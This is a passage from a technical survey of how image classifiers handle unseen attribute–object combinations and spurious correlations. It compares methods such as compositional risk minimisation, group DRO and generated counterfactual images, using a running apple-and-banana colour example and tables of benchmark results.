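The recovered type code is therefore the original one, and the loss is essentially the ordinary classification loss on that code. Removing this part of the training lowered the method's scores on most measures, but its benefit may come from the extra weight on classification rather than from simulated interventions.

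Another part of the loss is more likely to separate the factors. It penalises differences between the type codes of two images that share a type but have different attributes, so it also needs images of each fruit in several colours. The loss also pushes the type and attribute codes towards outright independence, which Funke and colleagues showed is the wrong target when the factors are correlated.

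In *FlowComposer*, He, Li and Chen (2026) measured how well such methods separate the factors. They took Troika, an earlier CLIP-based method with one branch for the attribute and one for the object, and tried to predict each label from the other branch. On the shoes, predictions of the type from the material branch were right 14.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% for random guessing. Predictions of the material from the type branch were right 7.7% of the time, compared with 5.7%. They conclude that information leaks between the branches.

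Leakage is likely, but the test cannot show how much. If material and type are correlated in the test images, even a perfect code for material helps to predict the type, just as a perfect colour code identifies every fruit in Set A. A fairer test would check whether the material branch distinguishes types of shoe made of the same material. The original test may also have missed some leakage, because He and colleagues only compared the branches with CLIP's text embeddings, and a classifier trained on the branches might have found more.

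Separating the branches still helped. When He and colleagues removed the part of Troika that does this, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen combinations fell from 55.4% to 51.4% on the shoes, and also fell on two other datasets. Their own method allows some leakage and tries to use it. It learns one direction that moves an image's features towards the text for its attribute, and another towards the text for its object. A small network then weights the two directions for each image. During training, each direction also has to work from the other branch's features.

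This raised the harmonic mean from 55.4% to 58.6%. When He and colleagues tried the two methods separately, the weighting added 3.4 points and the reuse of leaked features added 1.2. They also tried learning a single direction for each whole combination, and accuracy on unseen combinations dropped from 73.4% to 60.1%. A network that learns "leather sandal" as a whole can learn it only from leather sandals, instead of learning "leather" and "sandal" separately from many combinations.

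The published scores look much higher than those from 2020, partly because researchers now report them differently. They add a constant to the score of every unseen combination and vary that constant. The "unseen" accuracy is the highest accuracy on unseen combinations that any constant gives, so in effect the model only has to choose among the unseen combinations. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the accuracies on seen and unseen combinations over all constants. Atzmon and colleagues also reported both measures, so the results on the shoes can be compared.

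| Method | Pretrained network | Choosing among unseen combinations only | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | ResNet18 | 55.4% | 23.3 |
| CSP, which does not separate the factors | CLIP | 65.3% | 32.4 |
| Troika | CLIP | 73.4% | 41.8 |
| Troika with the additions of He and colleagues | CLIP | 74.9% | 46.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | CLIP | 77.1% | 46.4 |

CSP only adjusts the words that go into CLIP, and it did better than the 2020 method, so a good part of the progress comes from larger pretrained networks. The later methods also improve substantially on CSP, but separating the factors is not the only way they differ from it.

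Accuracy also depends on how many combinations the model can choose from. C-GQA, a dataset of everyday scenes, has nearly 300,000 possible combinations, but the usual test allows about 2,000 of them. When He and colleagues let the model choose from all combinations except those filtered out as implausible, accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 40.7% to 10.2%.

### Naming what to classify

All these methods need labels for both factors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use much less information, just the name of the general category, such as "bird". Their opening thought experiment is essentially Set A, with all waterbirds over water and all landbirds over land. The labels 0 and 1 could then refer to either the birds or the backgrounds, and the word "bird" makes clear that they refer to the birds.

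Their method divides the representation into a relevant and an irrelevant part. CLIP marks the regions of the image that match "a bird", and training makes the relevant part depend on those regions and the irrelevant part on the rest. At test time, the classifier uses only the relevant part. On a version of Waterbirds in which two of the four groups were absent from training, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 79.7%, compared with 56.5% for Group DRO. As the researchers gave more weight in training to making the parts of the representation independent, worst-group accuracy on a dataset of dogs rose at first and then fell.

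The approach works well for backgrounds because a bird and the water behind it occupy different parts of the picture, but an apple's shape and colour are in the same place. The word "fruit" would make the network focus on the apple instead of the table, but the network could still use the apple's colour. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping every feature that belongs to the general category, which for fruit would include colour, because people generally don't know which features will remain reliable.

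### Attributes that do not separate

Atzmon and colleagues assume that the object and the attribute are distinct aspects of the world, each with its own effect on the image. This is reasonable for fruit type and colour, but they point out that it fails for many ordinary phrases. White wine is yellow, and a small bear is larger than a large bird. Words such as "cute" or "comfortable" may not correspond to any physical process.

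Among things with the same colour label, the colour embedding should not depend on the object, and this condition causes trouble for "white". White wine and white cauliflowers share a label but look different, so a colour embedding that records the actual hue violates the condition. The independence loss would push the network to discard the hue, which it needs to recognise a white cauliflower. We can avoid this by labelling the wine "yellow", since the problem comes from the word rather than the picture.

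Relabelling is harder for "small", because its meaning depends on the animal. A network could learn what "small" looks like separately for each animal, but then it could not recognise a small bear if it had seen only large ones. It would need to learn the usual size of a bear and how "small" changes it. Yuan and colleagues leave such context-dependent attributes to future work. The weights in FlowComposer vary with the image, and a coat that is more visibly blue gets a higher weight for its attribute, but this changes how much the attribute counts rather than what it means.

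An attribute can also change the features used to identify the object. Slicing an apple removes its round outline, so a type embedding that relies on the outline would change even though the fruit is still an apple. The causal graph would need an arrow from "sliced" to the features that represent the type. The colour of the peel may then be some of the best remaining evidence that the fruit is an apple.

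## Which unseen combinations can be reached from the seen ones?

Keeping fruit type and colour separate in training can help a network recognise a yellow apple, but the training photographs may not contain enough information for it to do so. Under one assumption about how images are produced, the photographs in Set B determine what a yellow apple looks like, even though none of them shows one. The photographs in Set A, which has no green fruit, don't contain enough information to determine this.

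### Remedies that need the missing photographs

Reweighting draws training images from every combination equally often, regardless of how many images each has. Subsampling discards images until every combination has as many as the rarest one. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested both on benchmarks in which every combination occurs. With subsampling, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, about as good as with more complicated methods.

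On Set C, reweighting draws each of the ten yellow apples 50 times as often as each red one. A typical yellow apple in the earlier two-reading example has shape reading x_s = 1 and colour reading x_c = −1. The best classifier for Set C gives it a 13% probability of being an apple, and reweighting raises this to 88%. But Sets A and B already have 500 images of every combination they contain, so reweighting changes nothing for them.

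Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over networks: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Group DRO protects against any change in the proportions of the groups that occur in training. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% when a strong penalty on large parameters kept the network from memorising the training images. With only the standard penalty, worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. On Set A, however, the best classifier is equally accurate on red apples and yellow bananas, at 98.7%, so group DRO has no worse group to improve.

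Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different markets. It looks for a representation h for which the same final classifier g is the best one in every environment:

minimise Σ (error of g(h(x)) in environment e), where g must be optimal for h in every e

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows that stand in green pastures in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's. Because the percentage varies, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can detect that the pasture is an unreliable cue. For fruit, IRM could learn not to rely on green if green fruit were mostly apples at one market and mostly bananas at another. But if every yellow fruit at both markets is a banana, yellow predicts "banana" equally well at both, and the objective doesn't discourage using it. The original guarantee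 covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes.

### Adding energies

Mahajan and colleagues take a different approach, Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM), which starts from an assumption about how the factors combine. It uses energies, numbers that are low when an image fits a description. E_type(x, apple) is low if the image x looks like an apple, and E_colour(x, yellow) is low if it looks yellow. The assumption is that the probability of an image, given its type t and colour k, has the form

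p(x | t, k) = exp(−E_type(x, t) − E_colour(x, k)) / Z(t, k)

Here Z(t, k) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that adding two energies works like a logical AND, because the sum is low only if the image fits both descriptions.

The two-reading example already has this form. Write t = +1 for apples and −1 for bananas, and k = +1 for red and −1 for yellow. With noise of standard deviation 1 in the shape reading and 0.5 in the colour reading, the energies are

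E_type = (x_s − t)²/2

E_colour = 2(x_c − k)²

The difference between the energies of "apple" and "banana" is −2x_s, which depends only on the shape reading. Changing the colour does not affect this difference, so it is a causally disentangled representation of fruit type.

Adding energies is much less restrictive than adding pictures. The pixels of a yellow apple are not the sum of a shape picture and a colour picture, because a pixel is yellow only if it lies inside the apple's outline. Earlier theory required the output itself to be a sum. For instance, *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proved that models of the form f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) can extrapolate to new combinations of features under certain conditions. Adding energies also allows one combination to produce many different pictures.

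The assumption still has a strong consequence. For any colour k,

log p(x | apple, k) − log p(x | banana, k) = E_type(x, banana) − E_type(x, apple) + a constant

The energies on the right do not involve k, so whatever distinguishes green apples from green bananas must also distinguish yellow apples from yellow bananas, apart from a constant.

### Fruit arithmetic

This lets us work out the missing combination from three that occur in Set B:

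(apple, green) − (banana, green) + (banana, yellow) = (apple, yellow)

Start with the green apple. Subtracting the green banana removes "green" and leaves "apple" minus "banana". Adding the yellow banana cancels the "minus banana" and adds "yellow", which gives a yellow apple.

Suppose green fruit averages 0 on the colour reading. The table shows how well each combination fits the typical yellow apple. The score is the negative of the total energy, so a higher score means a better fit.

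| Combination | Fit |
|---|---|
| (apple, green) | −2 |
| (banana, green) | −4 |
| (banana, yellow) | −2 |
| (apple, yellow), by arithmetic | −2 − (−4) + (−2) = **0** |

This fruit best fits a combination that never occurred in training, the yellow apple. A classifier that considers only the four combinations in Set B gives the fruit a 47% probability of being an apple. If the classifier also considers yellow apples and red bananas, and treats all six combinations as equally likely, the probability rises to 88%.

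Mahajan and colleagues state the general rule by writing each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each value. In the order apple, banana, red, green, yellow, a yellow apple is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The discrete affine hull of a training set contains every combination whose list is a weighted sum of the lists of seen combinations. The weights can be negative but must sum to 1, like the +1, −1 and +1 above.

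Their theorem concerns a model with additive energies that matches the true distribution of images exactly for every seen combination. If the true distributions are additive too, the model also matches them for every combination in the hull. The proof is short:

1. For each seen combination, the learned total energy equals the true one plus a constant, which doesn't depend on the image.
2. The total energy has one term for each value, so the energy of a yellow apple is the energy of a green apple, minus that of a green banana, plus that of a yellow banana. This is true of both the learned and the true energies.
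3. The learned energy of a yellow apple is therefore the true one plus some combination of the constants, which is another constant.
4. A constant added to an energy changes Z by the same factor, so it cancels and the two distributions are equal.

No choice of weights produces a yellow apple from Set A. The yellow banana needs a weight of 1 to give a 1 for yellow, but a weight of 0 to give a 0 for banana. Adding green apples doesn't help, because yellow bananas are still the only bananas and the only yellow fruit. Adding only green bananas fails for a similar reason, because the red apple would need a weight of 1 to give a 1 for apple and a weight of 0 to give a 0 for red.

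### The path rule

With two attributes, we can check the hull by drawing a diagram with the fruits on the left, the colours on the right, and a line between each fruit and colour that occur together in training. A combination is reachable exactly when a path joins its fruit to its colour.

A path is enough because we can give its lines the weights +1, −1, +1 and so on. In Set B, the path from apple to yellow is apple–green–banana–yellow. Green and banana each belong to one line with weight +1 and one with weight −1, so they cancel and only apple and yellow remain.

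A path is also necessary. If none joins apple to yellow, then yellow lies outside the cluster of all fruits and colours that some path joins to apple. The weights on apple's lines must add up to 1 and those on every other fruit's lines to 0, so the weights of all the lines in the cluster add up to 1. But every colour in the cluster has weights that must add up to 0, because yellow is outside it, so the same total must also be 0. No weights can meet both requirements.

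| Training set | Yellow apple | Red banana |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | no path | no path |
| Set A plus green apples | no path | no path |
| Set A plus green bananas | no path | no path |
| Set B | apple–green–banana–yellow | banana–green–apple–red |
| Set A plus red bananas | apple–red–banana–yellow | seen |
| Set C | seen | banana–yellow–apple–red |

Photographs of red bananas would make the yellow apple reachable without photographs of any green fruit. Mahajan and colleagues say that Dong and Ma had already used a connected diagram of this kind as a condition for extrapolation.

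Mahajan and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists outside the hull. For Set A, we can add any function a(x) of the image to the energy of "apple" and subtract it from the energy of "red" without changing the total for red apples, so the model fits the training photographs just as well. But the total for yellow apples changes by a(x), and since we can choose a(x) freely, "yellow apple" could refer to almost any kind of picture.

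Few combinations are needed. To connect f fruits and c colours we need at least f + c − 1 lines, so two fruits and three colours need four of the six combinations, which is what Set B has. Fifty fruits and fifty colours need 99 of the 2,500, if we choose them well. For randomly chosen combinations of m attributes with d values each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that the number needed grows roughly like md + d log d, while the total is dᵐ. In simulations with two attributes of 10 to 50 values, CRM was about 90% accurate on one attribute with a fifth of the combinations in training. The simulated data satisfied the additive assumption exactly, so these results only test how many combinations are needed when that assumption holds.

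Similar arithmetic works to some extent on features that networks compute from real photographs. *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) builds a visual reference for an unseen pair, such as an object with a new attribute, from training images of other pairs. This was possible for every unseen test pair in three benchmarks. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) analyses image features that are sums of parts, one for each concept.

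### Turning the energies into a classifier

We cannot use p(x | t, k) directly because Z(t, k) is a sum over all possible images. CRM avoids computing it during training by predicting the combination from the image instead. Each seen combination gets the score

score(t, k) = −E_type(x, t) − E_colour(x, k) + log p(t, k) − B(t, k)

where p(t, k) is the combination's share of the training set and B(t, k) is a learned number, called the bias, that takes the place of log Z(t, k). The probability of a combination is exp(score) divided by S(x), the sum of exp(score) over all seen combinations.

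A yellow apple has no learned bias after training on Set B. Setting it to an arbitrary value would be risky, because an energy is only determined up to a constant and this constant affects how much weight the combination gets. CRM therefore calculates a new bias for every combination:

B*(t, k) = log of the average over training images of exp(−E_type(x, t) − E_colour(x, k)) / S(x)

This estimates Z for yellow apples from photographs of other fruit. It works because, after perfect training, S(x) is the probability of the image x in the training set, apart from a factor that cancels. Common images appear more often in the average, but dividing by S(x) reduces their weight by the same amount, so the result is the sum over all possible images that defines Z. In practice the estimate could be noisy, since it relies heavily on the few training images that resemble yellow apples.

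The whole procedure for the fruit is:

1. Count how often each combination occurs in training.
2. Take a pretrained network and add a layer with five outputs, one energy for each fruit and each colour. Train the network and the biases to predict the combination.
3. Calculate B* for all six combinations.
4. For a test image, replace the training shares p(t, k) with assumed test shares q(t, k), called the test prior. Unless told otherwise, CRM uses 1/6 for each combination.
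5. Convert the new scores to probabilities, and add those of red, green and yellow apples to get the probability of "apple".

Mahajan and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible classifier for the test data if the additive assumption holds, the trained classifier is exactly right, every test combination is in the hull, and q matches the true test shares.

### Using colour without relying on it

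CRM doesn't discard colour. How much colour affects the answer depends on the test prior. Return to red and yellow fruit only, with apples and bananas equally common, and let u be the assumed share of unusual combinations (yellow apples and red bananas). Then

log-odds of apple = 2x_s + log[((1 − u)·e^(8x_c) + u) / (u·e^(8x_c) + 1 − u)]

When u = 0, the second term is 8x_c, which gives the rule that misclassifies most yellow apples. When u = 0.5, the second term is 0 and only shape matters. When u is between 0 and 0.5, colour has a limited influence. For example, when u = 0.05, the second term stays between −2.9 and +2.9, however yellow or red the fruit looks.

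| Assumed share of unusual combinations | Probability that the typical yellow apple is an apple |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 95% | 99% |

The photograph and the energies are the same in every row, but the answer changes from "banana" to "apple" when the assumed share passes about 12%. In the last row, yellow is evidence for "apple", because nearly all yellow fruit would be apples.

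Giving every combination an equal share is reasonable if we know nothing about the test, or if we care most about the worst group. But it makes the classifier ignore colour, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary fruit. Mahajan and colleagues measured the trade-off by giving CRM the true test shares instead. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 34.1%. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.6%, while worst-group accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.2%.

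We could also estimate the shares from unlabelled test photographs. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, call this test-time label-shift adaptation. They argue that a spurious attribute can be useful when the rest of the image is ambiguous, much as a doctor interprets a positive test differently depending on how common the disease is among similar patients. Their classifier predicts both labels, and they correct its probabilities with

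p_test(t, k | x) ∝ p_train(t, k | x) · p_test(t, k) / p_train(t, k)

To find p_test(t, k), the method starts with the training shares, computes the corrected probabilities for every test photograph, averages them to get new shares, and repeats. The experiments used coloured handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and varied the correlation between the class and the other attribute. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did worse the further the correlation moved from its training value. Methods that ignore the attribute performed about equally well throughout. The adapted classifiers did better than those methods, because a strong correlation in either direction is useful to a classifier that has been adjusted for it.

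The correction works for Set C, but it fails for yellow apples after training on Set B because it divides 0 by 0. CRM's energies supply the missing number, so the two methods could be combined, using CRM to infer what a yellow apple looks like and the unlabelled photographs to estimate how common yellow apples are.

### Results with one combination removed

Mahajan and colleagues compared CRM with other methods in the test described earlier, which removes one group at a time and averages the results. Their datasets included MetaShift, which consists of photographs of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. In NICO++, 23 of the 360 groups were already missing from training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

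| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 39.0% | 60.5% | 35.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 28.7% | 40.1% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Group DRO | 42.3% | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.7% |
| Supervised logit adjustment | 77.3% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| CRM with the learned bias | 55.7% | 58.9% | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| CRM | 78.7% | 81.8% | 73.4% | 40.3% |

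The advantage is clearest on CelebA. Removing blond men, who are rare in the original data, is the case most like the yellow apple. Worst-group accuracy was then 27.7% with ordinary training, 51.7% with group DRO and 88.0% with CRM. When blond women, the larger blond group, were removed instead, accuracy fell to 73.3% with CRM and 4.0% with ordinary training.

Much of CRM's success comes from the calculated bias B*, so changing only the prior is not enough. With the learned bias, which training never adjusts for the missing group, worst-group accuracy was 23 points lower on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

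The evidence for additive energies is weaker on Waterbirds. Supervised logit adjustment, which corrects the class scores for how common each class is on each background, did almost as well, and the difference is within the margin of error. The NICO++ result is also weak, because CRM's lead of 5 points over ordinary training is about the size of its standard error of 4.3. NICO++ is also a poor test here, because the lowest accuracy among 360 groups depends a lot on chance when each group has only about 49 images on average.

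A harder version of CelebA added eyeglasses, hats and earrings to gender and hair colour, making 32 groups. With one group removed, worst-group accuracy was 63.2% with CRM, 34.3% with the next best method, 11.2% with group DRO and 0.9% with ordinary training. CRM may do better because it learns a separate energy for each attribute, while the other methods treated the four spurious attributes as one attribute with 16 values.

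When no group was missing, CRM had no such advantage. Group DRO was better on Waterbirds (87.3% against 86.0%), CelebA (91.0% against 89.0%) and MetaShift (80.7% against 74.7%). The simpler methods may be better for Set C, where yellow apples are rare.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The theorem behind the guarantee for Set B excludes the rule that uses shape only for green fruit, even though that rule also fits Set B perfectly. It does so by assuming that every combination can produce every image, however rarely, and that the trained classifier is right for all of them. This is plausible in the two-reading example, where about 2.3% of green fruits have a colour reading below −1. About 23 of the 1,000 green fruits in Set B therefore look at least as yellow as a typical yellow banana, and they show the network that shape still matters when a fruit looks yellow.

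Clear photographs in good light might contain no such fruits. The network could then learn type energies that depend on shape in green-looking pictures and on colour in the rest, without any training errors. Whether it does depends on the network, not on the path rule. Experiments by Eulig and colleagues are discouraging, because seeing some digits in several hues barely helped a network recognise another digit in new hues.

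This extrapolation may be easier on the image benchmarks than on fruit, because the spurious attribute in Waterbirds and MetaShift is the background, which is separate from the animal. None of these tests pairs an object's type with its own colour.

Additivity itself can also be false. Suppose yellow apples come from a longer variety than green apples. The arithmetic predicts a yellow fruit with the shape of a green apple, so the classifier may still take the real one for a banana. Set B can't reveal this problem because it has only the minimum number of combinations needed to reach the others. Adding red bananas would let us check whether apples and bananas differ in shape in the same way when they are red as when they are green, but it wouldn't test the assumption for yellow fruit.

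Finally, CRM needs a type label and a colour label for every training image. Mahajan and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest inferring the missing attribute labels first, as other researchers have done for rare combinations. Labels also matter for choosing a model's settings. Idrissi and colleagues found that average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when the validation images had no attribute labels. Even fully labelled validation images may not be enough when a combination is absent, because images that include no yellow apples can't be used to check which settings work for yellow apples.

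## Can generated images supply the missing combinations?

CRM calculates how well a photograph fits "yellow apple" without generating an image of one. Another approach is to add generated images to the training set. If a generator has separate controls for fruit type and colour, we can set them to "apple" and "yellow", generate a few hundred images, and label them "apple".

If the generated images are perfect, adding 500 yellow apples and 500 red bananas to Set A makes colour uninformative about the label. The best rule for the two readings then changes from 2x_s + 8x_c to 2x_s. Accuracy on yellow apples rises from 9.0% to 84.1%, and ordinary training is enough to find the new rule.

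We may not need a generator for a simple change of colour. Saranrittichai and colleagues made their test images by recolouring photographs in software, and the same method would work for training images. Generators are more useful for changes that are hard to program, such as a new background.

### Shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, split the generator into three networks. Each receives a class label and some random noise.

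1. The shape network outputs a mask m, which is 1 for pixels inside the object and 0 for pixels outside it.
2. The texture network outputs f, a picture filled with the object's surface.
3. The background network outputs b, a scene without the object.

A fixed formula then combines them, pixel by pixel:

image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

To generate a yellow apple, we give the shape network the label "apple" and the texture network the label "banana". Pixels inside the apple's outline take the banana's yellow, and the rest show the background.

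During training, all three networks receive the same label and must together produce an ordinary image. One network could learn to produce the whole image alone, so each has a constraint that prevents this. Training pushes the mask's values towards 0 and 1, so the mask cannot encode colour. For handwritten digits, the texture network's last layer cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, so the network cannot draw a shape. Neither constraint requires the same shape to occur in several colours. In principle, the method could therefore use Set A to generate a yellow apple, although the dimple around the stalk would be missing because the mask holds only the outline.

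For photographs, Sauer and Geiger needed the extra help of two pretrained networks. They started each of their own networks from BigGAN, a generator that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and found the objects with U2-Net, which was trained on 10,553 images with the main object marked.

The classifier has a shared network and several final classifiers, called heads. The generated images combine shapes, textures and backgrounds at random, and each head has to predict the label that one of the three networks received. For the painted yellow apple, the shape head should predict "apple" and the texture head "banana".

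The digit experiments used only the shape label. Colour or texture almost always matched the digit in training but was random in the test, where guessing would score 10%.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
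| Ordinary, plus images from a standard generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary, plus recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The third row is a useful control. Extra images barely help if they repeat the familiar combinations.

The results on ImageNet are more modest. On pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, the shape head chose the shape 54.8% of the time, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. The gap in accuracy between objects on typical backgrounds and objects on random ones shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but 2.8 of those 4 points came from lower accuracy on typical backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones.

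Sauer and Geiger average the log-probabilities of the heads for ImageNet, but this would be a mistake for our fruit. A perfect shape head has log-odds of 2x_s and a perfect colour head has log-odds of 8x_c. Their average is half of 2x_s + 8x_c, which gives the same answers as the rule that gets most yellow apples wrong. We would have to use the shape head alone to recognise yellow apples.

### Recombining learned codes

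*CODA* (Ou and Zhang, 2024) replaced the fixed formula with learned codes. Its first stage trains one encoder to produce a code z for the spurious attribute, here colour, and another to produce a code t for everything else. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from both codes, and a "decoy" classifier learns to predict the colour from z. The loss also penalises the information in each code, more heavily for z, so z should contain the colour and little else.

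The second stage takes t from one image and z from another and decodes them together into a new image. The new image keeps the label of the image that supplied t. The final classifier trains on the original images, with a penalty if its predictions change when the colour code changes.

Ou and Zhang tested this on digits where colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in training and 15% in the test. Worst-group accuracy rose from 2.1% with ordinary training to 71.7% with generated images. (They had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the highest accuracy to expect was about 75%.) But reweighting the groups, which needs no generated images, reached 71.6%. On CelebA, the method alone reached 83.7%, group DRO reached 88.2%, and the two together reached 89.3%. Adding generated images helped more on digits with more than two classes and colours, where it raised the worst-group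 accuracy of reweighting from 85.5% to 91.1%.

All of these training sets included exceptions, as Set C does. On Set A, the method could mislabel the images it generates. The code z has to predict red or yellow, which also determines whether the fruit is an apple or a banana. Storing the type again in t would add to the penalty, so the solution with the lowest penalty leaves it out. Combining the t of a red apple with the z of a yellow banana would then produce an ordinary yellow banana, which the method would label "apple".

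### Swapping backgrounds without any exceptions

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tests the case in which no training image breaks the correlation. It removes all landbirds over water and all waterbirds over land from the Waterbirds training set, leaving the background version of Set A.

Their method first trains a small network to find the bird, using 287 images in which people had marked the patches containing it. It then cuts the birds out, uses a pretrained infilling network to fill the holes, and pastes each bird onto a randomly chosen background. The classifier trains on the resulting images. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

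| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier method with exact outlines of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated Background Swapping | about 93% | 92.2% |

The method hardly needs the exceptions, whereas methods that reweight groups or retrain on balanced ones fail without them. The quality of the filling matters little, since using the picture's average colour instead of the infilling network lowered the score by only about 2 points. Marking too little of each bird lowered it much more, probably because parts of the original bird stayed in the background.

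This is strong evidence that a little outside knowledge can replace the missing combinations. Here, that knowledge is where the bird is and that the bird determines the label. Waterbirds is an easy dataset for the method, though, because its makers also pasted birds onto backgrounds. The method also did well on computer-generated vehicles, raising accuracy on the worst group from 9.5% to 87.2%.

Cutting out a red apple and pasting it onto the banana's table cannot produce a yellow apple, because only the background changes.

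### Editing with a pretrained model

A model that has seen millions of other pictures may already represent yellow separately from bananas. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use such a model, for instance CLIP, as a fixed encoder. They train a decoder that turns its representations back into images, and they collect a list of directions in the representation that stand for separate properties. With a direction v for "yellow", an edit is a single step:

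new representation = old representation + (c′ − c) · v

Here c measures how yellow the picture is now, and c′ is the highest value found in a set of real images. The limit keeps each edit within a range the decoder has learned. The new method is much faster than earlier ones, which search for each edit in hundreds of small steps. On one graphics processor, it made 14.3 edited faces per second, compared with 0.02 for the strongest earlier method. For images of tissue, the speeds were 0.35 and 0.02 images per second.

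Repairing a classifier starts with finding image edits that change its answer. Suppose that turning a red apple yellow changes the answer to "banana". A teacher then judges whether the fruit itself has changed in the edited picture. If it hasn't, the picture is added to the training set with the label "apple". The table shows roughly what share of the classifier's errors this removed on balanced test images.

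| Images | Spurious attribute matched the label in training | New method | Strongest earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple squares | 98% | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| Faces (blond hair) | 98% | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| Tissue (tumour) | 100% | 35.0% | 22.2% |

The tissue images are the closest to Set A, because the hospital matched the tumour label in every training image. The result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the earlier method had only one run.

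Much of the outside knowledge comes from the teacher. In most of these experiments, the teacher was another classifier trained on data without the bias, and someone who needed this method wouldn't have such a classifier. When a person instead made one decision per direction, the method worked just as well on the squares, but on faces the improvement fell from 32.7% to 20.9%. Edits can also change more than intended. On ImageNet, a direction for rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding tracks.

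Training on edited images can remove more errors than deleting the spurious direction, such as "yellow", from the representation. Bender and colleagues compared the two methods using classifiers that take the pretrained representation directly as input. On faces, training on edited images removed 70.6% of the errors, while deleting the direction removed 22.6%. They explain that the pretrained model spreads a property over several directions, so deleting one leaves the others in place.

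### Classifying with the generator

A generator can also classify images. Like the method of Atzmon and colleagues, a generative classifier works from label to image. It learns p(x | y), how likely an image x is given a label y, and picks the label with the largest p(x | y) · p(y).

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify a photograph, they add random noise to it and have the model predict that noise, once with the label "apple" and once with "banana". They repeat this with different noise and choose the label with the smaller average error.

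They trained every model from scratch, without labels for the spurious attribute. The first two rows and the last row show worst-group accuracy. The other rows show accuracy on data from new hospitals and on the worst-performing region in later satellite images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
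| Tissue images | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier was best on all five, although its average accuracy on the comments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier learns little more once a shortcut gives the right answer for most examples. A generator has to model the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird as well as the water.

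Does this help on Set A? We can check with the simplest generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, which the researchers also studied. It describes each class by a bell curve with the same spread. If the readings are independent, the weight on each one is

(average for apples − average for bananas) / variance

On Set A this gives 2/1 = 2 for shape and 2/0.25 = 8 for colour. The rule is again 2x_s + 8x_c, so it classifies the same 9.0% of yellow apples correctly. By Bayes' rule, the two kinds of classifier agree whenever both have learned the true probabilities, so any advantage must come from how they learn from limited data.

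Exceptions help only a little. On Set C, the ten yellow apples make the colour reading slightly less reliable for apples, so its weight falls from 8 to about 6.8 and the rule gets about 12% of yellow apples right. A generator that modelled the red and yellow apples exactly would get 23% right, the best possible for Set C's proportions.

How clearly the shape can be read matters more. In the artificial data of Li and colleagues, the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the reliable feature had noise of 0.15. The generative classifier barely used the spurious feature after 16 examples. When they raised the reliable feature's noise to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary classifier on both common and rare groups. The shape reading in our example has noise of 1. If the noise were 0.15, the weight on shape would be about 89 and the rule would recognise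 practically every yellow apple, even after training on Set A.

It is hard to know which case real fruit resembles. A diffusion model adds up its errors over the whole picture, and colour affects nearly every pixel of a fruit, so the predicted label might still depend mostly on colour. The method is also slow, since the model must process each photograph many times for every label.

### Can a generator paint what it has never seen?

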